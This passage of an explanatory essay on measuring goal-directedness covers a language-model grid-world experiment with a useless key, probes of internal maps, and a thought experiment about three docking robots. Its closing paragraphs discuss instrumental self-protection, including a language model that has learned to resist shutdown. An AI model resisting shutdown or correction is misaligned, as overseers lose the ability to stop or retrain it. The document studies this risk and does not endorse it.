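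The researchers also tested how the model handled a means to an end. In one version, it had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference between the routes would collect it in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

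This experiment removes the reason for a useful step and checks whether the model still takes it, which is what a test of instrumental self-preservation needs to do. Here the behavior partly persisted. The key may have acquired value of its own, as in Marklund and colleagues' account of treating means as ends, or the model may just associate keys in grids with things to collect. Comparing the model's behavior with the optimal route can't distinguish between these explanations.

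For that reason, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They used probes to recover a coarse map, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This helps in judging mistakes, because a wrong turn on the real grid can be sensible on an inaccurate map. As the model reasoned before a move, its internal activity came to represent less of the general layout and more of the next step.

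The setting is narrow. The researchers let the model see the whole grid, partly because they had found that language-model agents, including leading ones, backtracked pointlessly when they could see only part of it. The goal also came from the prompt, so the results are evidence about how a model pursues an assigned goal, not about whether it has any of its own.

Some critics doubt that behavioural measures can measure goal-directedness at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues, in Arghal and colleagues' summary, that these methods falter when goals are coarse or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain, and when several agents interact. For instance, a model told to "tidy up the server" has no single best action against which to compare its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and others that limits what an observer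 can infer about an agent's goals when the agent's world model differs from the real environment. Earlier work had shown that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent observes everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, which no language model does.

### The three robots again

The owner of the docking robots can still learn a lot by experiment, as long as the experiments test more than ordinary nights. Suppose the owner first moves the dock to the bedroom. Later, when the dock is back in the hall, a guest falls asleep in the hall, and the owner wants to replace points for clean rooms with points for staying out of the hall.

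| Situation | Rule robot | Table robot | Search robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | Docks | Docks | Docks |
| Someone pushes it a metre off course | Docks | Docks | Docks |
| The dock is in the bedroom | Follows the beacon to the bedroom | Drives to the empty spot in the hall | Goes to the bedroom, once its floor plan includes the move |
| Only staying out of the hall counts | Docks in the hall | Docks in the hall | Stays out and lets its battery run down |

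Moving the dock shows that the table robot is inflexible, but it makes the rule robot and the search robot look equally flexible. The rule robot does as well with a beacon and one line of code as the search robot does with a floor plan and a search. Changing the objective shows the difference between them. The rule robot has no objective to change, so an engineer would have to write a new rule. The table robot needs a new table from the factory. Only the search robot's next choice follows directly from the new scores, and in this case it gives up its own charge.

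The Bayesian test would probably classify the table robot as an agent on ordinary nights, because "it wants clean rooms" is a shorter description of its behaviour than its table. After the trip to the empty spot, the test would start to favour "device", unless the observer also allowed for a mistaken belief about where the dock is. An observer can make almost any goal fit the behaviour by adding enough mistaken beliefs, so the test needs some penalty for adding them.

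A large enough lookup table could also pass every experiment so far. With 1,000 positions on the floor, 100 levels of charge and 16 combinations of clean and dirty rooms, it needs 1.6 million entries. Covering 1,000 possible places for the dock and ten objectives raises that to 16 billion, which at one byte each would fit on a cheap memory card. The robot would then respond to a moved dock or a new objective exactly as the search robot does. But if 20 pieces of furniture might each be present or absent, the table needs about a million times as many entries. Success across changes that nobody could have prepared for is therefore good evidence that a machine works out its actions as it goes. It doesn't show how the machine does so, since a trained network might do the same without a separate search program.

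To find that out, someone has to look inside the robot. An engineer could edit the search robot's stored floor plan to put the dock in the bathroom. If the robot then drives to the bathroom, its predictions are producing its choices. The table robot has entries instead of a floor plan, and changing one entry affects one movement. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test by editing their Sokoban agent's plans. Response times offer a hint without looking inside, because a search may take longer on a difficult route, while a lookup takes the same time on every route. However, a designer could easily hide this difference by adding a delay.

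Inspecting the table robot or ACAS X doesn't settle whether it has a goal. Someone who follows Dennett can answer yes, while the answer under Kenton's test depends on whether the factory counts as part of the system. People who answer differently can still agree on every fact about the robot and on what it will do next.

The facts they agree on have practical consequences for self-protection. The table sends the robot to its dock because a search at the factory found that charge was useful for cleaning rooms. That instrumental reason played a part only in the factory search, so the robot will go on protecting its battery even when no room needs cleaning and the owner would rather it stayed away. Changing the search robot's objective is enough to stop it. If training has left a language model with a stored habit of resisting shutdown, the habit might survive a change of goal, as the table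 robot's would, and the model's developers would have to train it again.
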